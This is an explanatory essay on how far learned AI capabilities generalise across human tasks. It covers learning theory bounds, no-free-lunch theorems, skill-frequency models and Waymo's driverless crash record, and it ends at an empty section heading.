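# How broadly learned AI capabilities generalise across human tasks, and what evidence bears on it

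## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program works out how to do a task from examples, called its training data. Older software followed rules written by a programmer. Machine learning is useful because the programs can generalise, meaning they perform well on cases that were not in the training data. A program trained on photographs of ten thousand cats, for example, generalises if it can also recognise other cats.

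Learned systems now drive cars, pick out objects in military imagery, watch industrial machines for signs of failure, write programs and prove theorems. Some people take this record as a reason to expect AI that can do nearly anything a person can do. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Learning from data has worked in driving, in military imagery and in industrial monitoring.
2. These tasks differ greatly from one another.
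3. Most other human tasks also leave data behind, or allow a system to practise.
4. Therefore learning from data should reach nearly any human task.

Learning has worked for tasks as different as steering through traffic and detecting a worn bearing in a pump, which suggests that the method works more or less regardless of the task. Success with only cars, lorries and buses would be weaker evidence, because the reason might be something peculiar to roads.

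The premise about data and practice is easy to accept too quickly. A car with cameras records the road ahead and every turn of the wheel, and thousands of other drivers make similar turns every day. A chief executive makes perhaps a few dozen large decisions in a career, learns only years later, if ever, whether they were right, and cannot go back and test the alternatives. Tasks with so little data and feedback might be a small part of human work or a large one, and we can't tell which from the argument.

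### Two readings of the conclusion

"Learning should reach nearly any human task" can mean that one learning method can produce a good system for each of many tasks, given data for each (method generality). It can also mean that one trained system can do many tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for (system generality). People often offer evidence for method generality as though it established system generality, and this mistake is easy to make with game-playing programs.

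Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. AlphaZero played against itself, starting with random moves. Its neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings, took in a board position and put out a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search procedure used those numbers to look ahead and choose a move. When the game ended, the training program scored it as a win, a draw or a loss, then adjusted the network to bring its forecast closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. This process was repeated with more games, which were generated on 5,000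 specialised processors.

AlphaZero used the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, to learn three games. It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the best program for shogi (Japanese chess) in under two hours, and AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind program for the board game Go, in eight. These results are strong evidence of method generality, but not of system generality, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well, and that the designers built the network's input and output layers by hand for each game.

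*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives what seems the right explanation of why it feels natural to infer general ability from skill at one task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and could presumably have used that ability to learn other things. Skill at chess is therefore decent evidence of wider talent in a person. The same inference doesn't hold for a machine, because it may have acquired its skill in another way.

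Developers build language models, the programs behind chatbots, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous, loosely sorted collection of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to suit it to some use, and they often add reinforcement learning as well. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares language models with AlphaGo. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised programs at one language task after another. This shows at least some system generality, though within text-based tasks.

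The premise about data also matters more if only method generality holds. In that case, AI can learn only the tasks for which somebody has gathered data or built a place to practise, and this has to be done task by task. If system generality holds, a system might manage a task that leaves hardly any data, such as the chief executive's job, because it learned what it needed elsewhere. If the successes in driving, imagery and monitoring each came from a purpose-built system, they are direct evidence for method generality but only weak evidence for system generality.

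### How far a system has to generalise

Generalisation is also a matter of degree. The training distribution is the range and frequency of the cases a system learned from, and frequency matters as much as range. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) shows the effect of frequency in driving world models, which are programs that generate video of what might happen next on the road. A model trained mostly on routine driving produces convincing footage in which imminent collisions end harmlessly. Crashes are part of driving, but they are rare in the ordinary recordings the model learned from.

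Chollet grades generalisation from "local" (new examples from a familiar distribution) through "broad" (a whole domain of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee) to "extreme" (entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones). A slightly simpler division into three distances is enough here, and driving gives an example of each.

The shortest distance is to new cases of the same task. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,000 recorded traffic scenes from each city, 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. A system trained on the Boston training scenes and then tested on the other Boston scenes encounters new junctions and cars, but they are similar to the ones it was trained on.

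When a system does the same task under changed conditions, the cases it meets in use differ from those it learned from. This difference is usually called distribution shift. When Wang and colleagues moved their Boston system to Singapore, where traffic drives on the other side and the roads have a different layout, it reached its goal in 42% of the test scenes. They then built a simulator from Singapore's map, speed limits and traffic density, and had copies of the system practise in it together. The system earned a reward for reaching a goal and penalties for colliding, leaving the road or straying too far from the driving habits it learned in Boston. Success rose to over 90% without any recordings of humans driving in Singapore. This is decent evidence that practice can substitute for data, but the tests took place in simulation, in scenes nine seconds long, and the practice required a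 detailed map of the place where the system would drive.

Some changes in conditions reduce performance less. *4D-WAM* (2026) describes a driving model that was trained on a single dataset and planned accurate paths through another company's recordings, which came from different cameras and included a kind of night scene that was rare in its training data. But the evaluation was qualitative, based on example scenes without a success rate, so the result can't be compared with the 42%.

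Commercial practice suggests that companies can extend an AI capability to new conditions, but that doing so takes work. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the robotaxi company's own account, reports that its cars handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it is still preparing them for snowier weather. According to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026), the company's preparations there begin with mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel.

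Chollet points out that a situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who anticipated it and built in what the system would need. When a self-driving car copes with fog, its success is due partly to what the system learned and partly to engineers who knew about fog. Only situations new to both test the system and its developers' preparation together, and a claim about nearly any task depends on how the system handles those situations.

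The longest distance a capability can generalise is to a different task. A human taxi driver can also lift a suitcase into the boot, settle an argument about the fare and, after some instruction, work a forklift in a warehouse. The driving system that Wang and colleagues trained outputs only small changes in position and heading, so it cannot even attempt to settle the argument. A foundation model has at least a chance at different tasks, because a great many of them can be posed and answered in text.

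Generalisation to a different task is measured as transfer, a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Transfer can be negative as well as positive, because training on a new task can damage an old skill. The border between a changed condition and a different task is partly a matter of convention. For example, driving on the left could count as either for someone who learned to drive on the right. The amount of transfer claimed can therefore depend on where a researcher draws the line.

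### One ability or many

Most evidence about what AI systems can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and every system faces the same questions. But Chollet argues that developers can get a high score by using enough training data or building in enough knowledge of the task, and that one cannot tell from the score alone how much of it came from either.

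Epoch AI's statistical analysis finds that new models tend to beat earlier ones on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI offers two explanations, which it calls the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world (the shared-ability hypothesis), one underlying ability drives performance on most tasks, so improving it improves nearly everything. In the contingent world (the separate-skills hypothesis), abilities are largely independent and each needs its own data and effort. Scores rise together there only because customers want many abilities and developers work on all of them.

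Benchmark scores would look roughly the same whether models have a shared ability or separate skills, so distinguishing the two hypotheses requires other tests. One test is to train a model hard on mathematics without training it further on law. Its law scores should rise too if there is a shared ability, and stay the same if skills are separate. A second test is to give strong models an unusual task that no developer had in mind. They should do well on it if there is a shared ability, and poorly if skills are separate. Epoch AI proposes roughly this second test, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training and so cannot say what counts as unusual.

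Developers' spending is a third source of evidence. They pay for specialised training material for one industry after another, which would be puzzling if a single ability accounted for performance across tasks. Epoch AI counts this spending as evidence for separate skills, and as stronger evidence than anything in its own statistics. It is not decisive, since training on that material might also improve performance on other tasks.

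These are two ends of a scale, and the truth could easily lie between them, with some skills improving together and others separately. The separate-skills hypothesis doesn't imply weak or narrow AI, because a single model could do thousands of tasks if its developers had paid for thousands of kinds of training. Steve Newman asks, and Epoch AI repeats, how far developers can get by putting an enormous number of things into the training distribution. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle. But this kind of progress lasts only as long as developers keep spending money and effort on it, and it doesn't help with tasks that nobody thought to include.

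### What to count

Assessing a claim about nearly any human task requires a list of human tasks. The most usable one comes from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. O\*NET's *Task Statements* contains 18,838 entries, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0, and the rest are "supplemental". The list covers 923 occupations, according to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. The ratings come from people who do the jobs and from experts on them. An August 2026 update refreshed task ratings for 205 occupations and emerging tasks for 49, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

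Such a list is valuable because its compilers had other purposes and did not select entries for whether a computer could do them. By contrast, the argument's three examples were chosen because learning had worked on them, so they are weak evidence of how well it works on other tasks.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues for judging models by their generality across tasks instead of by their "intelligence". Its proof that performance carries over from some tasks to others explicitly assumes that the tasks were drawn independently from a distribution over tasks. A random sample from O\*NET could meet that condition, at least for the tasks it lists, but a set made up of driving, military imagery and industrial monitoring is far from meeting it.

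The list gives filing papers the same weight as surgery, and similar work in twenty occupations can appear twenty times. "90% of human tasks" could also mean quite different things depending on which list is used and what it counts. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, count 232 work activities in O\*NET and about 14,000 skills in ESCO, the European Commission's counterpart. They warn that a full list is too long to interpret, that a short one is hard to justify on principle, and that lists of professional skills may go out of date as AI changes the work itself.

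An average over tasks can also hide failures. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a model "jagged" when its strengths and weaknesses form a different pattern from people's. They propose scoring each task by how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, then taking the spread of those scores. A model equally good or equally bad at everything, relative to people, has a spread of zero. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above and 0.47 above, respectively. Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the calculation, but they show that a weakness in one model can disappear in a later one, so a list of current failures is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

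Written tests cannot show whether a machine can do physical or social work. A model can correctly explain how to turn a patient in bed or fit a pipe under a sink without being able to do either. The same goes for calming a frightened child or keeping a crew's trust through a bad week. O\*NET includes paid work of these kinds but leaves out unpaid work such as running a household, even though Chollet's example of broad generalisation is a domestic robot that can make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The premise about data also looks weakest for physical and social work. A plumber's working day, for example, may leave far less text than a programmer's.

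## What learning theory permits and rules out

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics concerned with when a program can learn from examples. In simple cases, it gives an exact answer to how much data is enough to learn a task. It also includes some results about what cannot be learned from any amount of data.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose a program has to answer a yes/no question, such as whether a car should brake. A hypothesis is one candidate rule for answering it, and the program chooses from a fixed set of hypotheses called H. It goes through a number of examples that come with the right answers and picks a hypothesis that fits them all. IISc's *Lecture-06*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, gives the number of examples that makes this safe:

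m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of hypotheses in the set H, and ln is the natural logarithm. The user accepts an error rate of up to ε on new cases, and a probability of up to δ that examples unrepresentative by chance will lead to a hypothesis with a higher error rate. The guarantee assumes that some hypothesis in H makes no errors, that the examples are independent, and that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples.

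*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives the bound as follows. Call a hypothesis bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

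With 2^100 hypotheses (a 31-digit number), an accepted error rate of 1% (ε = 0.01) and a 5% chance of a misleading sample (δ = 0.05), ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Their sum is 72.3, and dividing it by 0.01 gives about 7,230 examples.

This is surprisingly few, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds just 69 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest every C++ program up to a billion bits long as one possible H. By the same formula, about 70 billion examples would be enough to learn any task that one of those programs does perfectly. The formula gives only the number of examples needed, though, and trying all those programs one by one would take an impossible amount of computing.

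The formula gives a much weaker guarantee for the chief executive, who makes only a few dozen big decisions in a career. With 50 examples, a 10% error rate and the same δ, the guarantee holds only for a choice among at most seven hypotheses. Someone who learns from so few cases must have used knowledge from elsewhere to narrow the choice beforehand.

The assumption of a perfect hypothesis is also unrealistic for most tasks. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example, two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, so no rule based on colour and softness is always right. Without the assumption, the best available guarantee is that the error rate on new cases will be close to the error rate on the examples. By IISc's formula for this case, getting the two rates within one percentage point of each other takes about 365,000 examples with the same H and δ, roughly fifty times as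 many as before.

More data can make up for the lack of a perfect hypothesis, but not for test cases that come from a different distribution. In a town where every traffic signal has a red lamp above a green one, "stop when the red lamp is lit" and "stop when the top lamp is lit" both fit every example, whether there are 7,230 or a billion. In another town, where green is on top, a car following the second rule would be wrong at every signal. The derivation fails here because it relies on a bad hypothesis eventually getting a training example wrong, which won't happen if the hypothesis is wrong only on cases outside the training distribution.

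A change in how often each kind of case occurs can also raise the error rate by itself, because ε is an average over cases. If emergencies make up 0.5% of the examples, a rule that mishandles every one of them can still meet the 1% target. Its error rate rises to at least 10% on a road where emergencies make up 10% of cases.

### No learner is best at everything

In the sample bound, someone has to choose H before learning starts. The "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, rule out a learner that needs no such choice and does well on every task.

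In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the theorems with the task of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. There are eight kinds of bowl, and 256 ways of assigning "yes" or "no" to them. If a learner has tried six kinds and none was tasty, four possibilities remain for the other two.

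| Seventh kind tasty? | Eighth kind tasty? | Errors if the learner predicts "no" for both | Errors if the learner predicts "yes" for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 2 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1** |

Whether the predictions continue the pattern ("no") or reverse it ("yes"), they average one error in two, the same as tossing a coin. So does any other pair of predictions, and the result would be the same if some of the first six bowls had been tasty.

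Wolpert and William Macready extended the result in 1997 to search, where a program tries inputs one at a time to find the one with the lowest value. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a program that always moves towards lower values with one that always moves towards higher values. Across all possible ways of assigning values to inputs, each beats the other equally often.

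The averages are equal because the theorem gives every row of the table the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since six bowls then carry no information about the other two. Wolpert uses equal weights as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world, and concludes that a learner does well only to the extent that its built-in preferences match the problems it meets.

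Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a weaker version that needs no averaging. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does well. This rules out a universal learner. But the other learner may be a program that ignores the data and always outputs the right answers to that one task, so the result doesn't imply that there is a better way to learn the task. It also doesn't imply that anyone would want the task done.

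### Why real tasks are easier than random ones

People often cite the no free lunch theorems to argue that each problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real tasks have much more pattern than random ones, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns.

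Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple a piece of data is by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because there is no shorter way to produce them than to list them. Patterns are rare because there are few short programs, so at most 1 in 512 strings of any given length can be shortened by even ten bits. The no-free-lunch average is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless data.

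To check that real data differ from random data, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the correct answers in collections of photographs and of tabular data. The answers usually shrank greatly, which would be almost impossible if they were random. They then took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each number into a pixel, and gave the images to networks designed for photographs. The networks still made good predictions on new cases, even though the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing.

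GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. This preference for simple patterns seems to come partly from the networks' design, because GPT-2, an earlier model, tended to produce simpler sequences than chance would even before training, when its parameters were still random.

This is decent evidence for method generality, and it helps explain how one family of methods can learn both to steer a car and to detect a worn bearing. It is weaker evidence for system generality, because the researchers trained the networks for photographs and tables separately on each dataset. The datasets also aren't a fair sample of human tasks, because people had already collected them for machine learning.

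Wolpert had already answered a similar argument from Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. He replied that the theorems allow some learners to be better than others if we assume that the world favours short programs. He is right that this assumption doesn't follow from logic alone. But researchers can investigate whether it holds for the tasks people care about, and Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest that it often does.

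A preference for simplicity has limits even when the assumption holds. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a fixed amount of computing on each input, so they can't carry out many simple procedures. The preference also doesn't help with the traffic signals, because "stop when the top lamp is lit" is about as simple as "stop when the red lamp is lit".

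### What changes when the conditions change

The sample bound offers no guarantee under distribution shift, but Ben-David and colleagues derived another that does. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) restates it. The "source" is the distribution the system learned from, the "target" is the one it meets in use, and for any hypothesis in H:

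target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

The divergence measures how much the two distributions differ in how often pairs of hypotheses in H disagree. Each pair has one disagreement rate on source cases and another on target cases, and half the divergence is the largest gap between these rates over all pairs. The two traffic-signal rules never disagree in the town they came from and always disagree in the other town, so the gap is 100 percentage points and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate in the other town.

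The best joint error is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single hypothesis achieves. It is small if one hypothesis predicts well on both the source and the target.

In an invented example, a driving system that chooses wrongly in 2% of scenes in its home city is moved to a new one. The two rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between the cities disagree in 5% of scenes at home and 15% in the new city, so half the divergence is 10 points. The best single rule errs in 1% of scenes at home and 2% in the new city, for a joint error of 3%. The system's error in the new city is then at most 2 + 10 + 3 = 15%.

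More training in the home city can reduce only the source error in the sum. The divergence reflects how much the new city's scenes differ from the home city's in ways that matter to the choice of rule, as Singapore's did when Wang and colleagues moved their Boston system there. Training in a wider range of cities might reduce the divergence.

The joint error is the hardest to deal with, because it reflects conflict between what is correct in the two places. Suppose drivers may turn right on a red light at home but not in the new city, and nothing in view shows which law applies. If such junctions make up 10% of scenes in each city, any single rule has a joint error of at least 10%, however much data the developers collect. Telling the system which city it is in would make a correct rule possible, but the system still couldn't learn the new city's law from examples from home.

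The bound is a worst case, and the real error may be far lower. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a bound of this type as loose because it doesn't account for anything developers do to adapt the system. The bound also treats each decision separately, whereas a driver's mistake changes the next scene. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that measuring the joint error usually requires some target cases with correct answers. Developers therefore can't use the bound to show that a system will be safe in a new place until they have collected data there.

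### Common skills and rare skills

Even within one training distribution, a system learns some things before others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) model this order in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a network either has or lacks. In their model, networks learn the most frequently used skills first. The share of cases that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number that sets how steeply frequency falls. To learn a skill, a network needs some minimum number of training examples that use it.

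The table below shows this calculation for α = 1 and a minimum of 100 examples, assuming that each case needs exactly one skill. Both values are invented.

| Rank of skill | Share of cases that need it | Training examples before the network learns it | Share of cases still needing an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 160 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 16,000 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 1.6 million | 0.6% |
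| 1,000 | 0.00006% | 160 million | 0.06% |

The average improves smoothly because each new skill affects only a small share of cases. But a test of the hundredth skill alone would show failure for the first 1.6 million examples and success soon after. The model thus explains why developers see average error fall steadily as models and datasets grow, while some abilities appear quite suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea by training a small network on an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. The network learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while its average error fell smoothly.

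The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the errors of Pythia, a family of small language models, on about 10 million fragments of text. Some predictions improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. This could be because most predictions draw on many skills, or because learning isn't made up of separate units. Michaud and colleagues say that assuming separate units is probably their riskiest assumption. The later paper *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that their model of learning accurately predicts how error falls as networks get larger, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training.

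If the model is roughly right, rare skills matter a great deal in language. Pythia's errors fell with model size at a rate that implies an α of about 0.083, much lower than in the table, so skill frequency falls slowly and the tail of rare skills is very long. At that value, the formula implies that the thousand most common skills would cover a little under half of all cases, and the million most common about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that network size and the amount of non-repeated data jointly limit how many skills a model learns, so developers can't reach the tail just by building larger networks.

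"Rare" here means rare in the training data, not unimportant or difficult. Calming a frightened child is a common task, but text that would teach anyone to do it may be rare. Developers can get a model to learn a skill earlier by adding examples of it, as they do when they buy specialised training material.

The model is close to the separate-skills hypothesis because, in it, learning one skill doesn't help a system learn another. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills may instead depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If a rare skill is mostly a new combination of common ones, a system might need far fewer examples of it than the table suggests, which would be closer to the shared-ability hypothesis.

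### What theory leaves to experiment

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that is best on every conceivable task, but not one that is good at all human tasks, which are a tiny and unusually orderly subset of those. People already learn these tasks, and the theorem applies to people too, to the extent that their learning follows fixed rules.

How hard it would be to build such a system depends on how much one task's cases differ from another's, whether a single rule can serve both, and how many rare skills are combinations of common ones. These facts can't be derived mathematically, so researchers have to find them by training systems on some tasks and testing them on others, or by deploying them in unfamiliar conditions. If a system does well in such a trial where no bound guaranteed success, the result doesn't contradict the theory, because the bounds describe the worst case.

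## The record of learned driving

Driverless taxis are a large-scale trial of this kind. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. NetChoice, a technology trade group, says Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, about ten times as many as two years earlier. In November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*.

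### How a learned driver works

A Waymo car has cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the car uses their signals to drive. A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines the signals over time to identify objects around the car, such as a cyclist or a parked van, and produce numbers that summarise the scene. A second network, the world decoder, uses these outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car. A separate program checks each path before the car follows it.

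Driving models can predict and plan much as language models generate text. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo research model that predicts small movements instead of fragments of text. It takes in the road layout, the traffic lights and the last five seconds of everyone's motion, then predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users, one step at a time. To make it drive, the researchers gave it a route and briefly trained it to output only the car's own path. In simulation, it generated 128 possible paths and chose one that was typical of the set and made good progress. It drove the first tenth of a second of that path, then planned again.

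Waymo used to train its system mainly on recordings of human drivers. Its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover, and a "critic" model searches the driverless trips for poor driving. For each case it finds, Waymo generates a better response, trains the system on it and tests the result in a simulator, so one car's mistake can lead to a correction in every car. The system also practises in the simulator by reinforcement learning.

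The system also includes a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then fine-tuned it on driving. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire beside a clear lane, where the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route even though it could physically use the lane. Few cars have encountered a burning vehicle, so this would be a case of knowledge from outside driving improving driving. But Waymo gives only this example and doesn't measure how many errors the model prevents, so we can't tell how much it contributes to the fleet's record.

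### What more data and computing add

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes on recordings of 5.6 million miles of human driving. Prediction error fell roughly as a power law, meaning each tenfold increase in computing cut the error by about the same proportion.

They also put the models in control of a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures also fell steadily with more computing. This matters because a model that predicts recorded drivers accurately can still drive badly if small errors take it into situations those drivers never encountered.

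The improvement was slowing by the end, and a curve with a floor fitted the results better than a pure power law. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor comes mostly from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the simplified description of each scene. It might also reflect how unpredictable people are.

For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data. The researchers suggest this may be because most driving data show uneventful driving, such as going straight ahead, so a model needs a lot of data to learn anything unusual. This fits Michaud and colleagues' account of rare skills, as does another team's finding, summarised in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), that adding rare scenarios to the training data improved driving more than adding random ones.

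Baniodeh and colleagues also trained models only on the movements of other road users and then tested them on the Waymo car's own movements. Ten miles of observing others helped as much as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. A system could therefore learn something from passing traffic in a new city. However, Waymo's own cars made all the recordings, so the data only covered traffic near a Waymo.

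### How the crash record compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The table shows how many crashes with any reported injury occurred per million miles up to June 2026, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
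| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| **All five** | **271.3** | **0.67** | **3.77** | **−82%** |

Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the baseline. The largest reduction was at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. The smallest was in rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

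The column of Waymo's rates is probably the most informative about generalisation. The human rate varies more than threefold between areas, while Waymo's varies less than twofold. A system that had only memorised Phoenix would not do this well in San Francisco, but these rates also reflect whatever local work Waymo did in each city.

The human baseline comes from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash count to allow for the 32% not reported to police. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which Waymo researchers led.

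The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% below the human rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The check is not fully independent, because the mileage figures came from Waymo.

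IIHS's results vary more between cities than Waymo's own. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. The Austin figure is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. A typical human driver would have about two reportable crashes in that distance.

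The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. The 35% figure covers all reportable crashes, while Waymo's 90% covers only those with injuries, and the years differ too. Another likely reason for the gap is that Waymo weights its baseline towards the places where its cars drive, which are often dense areas with more crashes, whereas IIHS used the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the size of the reduction depend on a statistical model of where people crash.

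Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they have no passengers to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes were empty. Among the crashes compared with human ones, somebody was hurt in 44% of those with a passenger aboard and 28% overall. If those proportions held for Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet that always carried passengers would have about 1.04, and the reduction relative to human drivers would be 72% instead of 82%. Dropping the allowance for unreported human crashes as well would reduce it to about 59%. These rough calculations use assumptions deliberately unfavourable to Waymo, and the gap is still large.

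Newer cars don't seem to explain the gap either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars.

There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's system drives more safely than the average person on ordinary streets in these cities. The evidence does not cover freeways or snow, which these cities hardly get. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the system is safer than an alert, sober driver.

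### What happens in a new city

Waymo's accounts of its launches describe roughly the same steps each time:

1. Employees drive the cars by hand to map the area.
2. The system drives with a specialist at the wheel.
3. Waymo compares its driving with a proven baseline and looks for local peculiarities.
4. Engineers refine the system where necessary and test it in simulation and on the road.
5. The cars drive without a specialist, at first only for employees.
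6. Invited members of the public can ride, and later anyone can.

Waymo opened its service in Houston and Dallas to invited riders in February 2026 and to everyone in August. It treated driverless testing on Dallas's freeways as a further stage, and it put specialists back at the wheel when it moved the system to a new model of car. The company hopes to carry its first passengers in Madrid in 2027, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*.

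Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* claims that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". The pace of expansion is consistent with this. IIHS dates the first public driverless service to Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Eleven more cities followed in the next two years or so. But by then Waymo also had far more money and staff, and had learned how to run depots and deal with city officials.

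Waymo's accounts don't include how well its system drove in Houston on the first day, before anyone adjusted it, or how much engineers changed, so they can't be used to measure how much of its ability transfers unaided. The closest substitute is Wang and colleagues' simulated move from Boston to Singapore, where local practice more than doubled the success rate. Waymo's system learned from far more driving, so it probably starts out much better in a new city. London and Singapore, both on Waymo's list of future cities, will be a harder test than another American city because traffic there drives on the left.

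### Failures in unusual conditions

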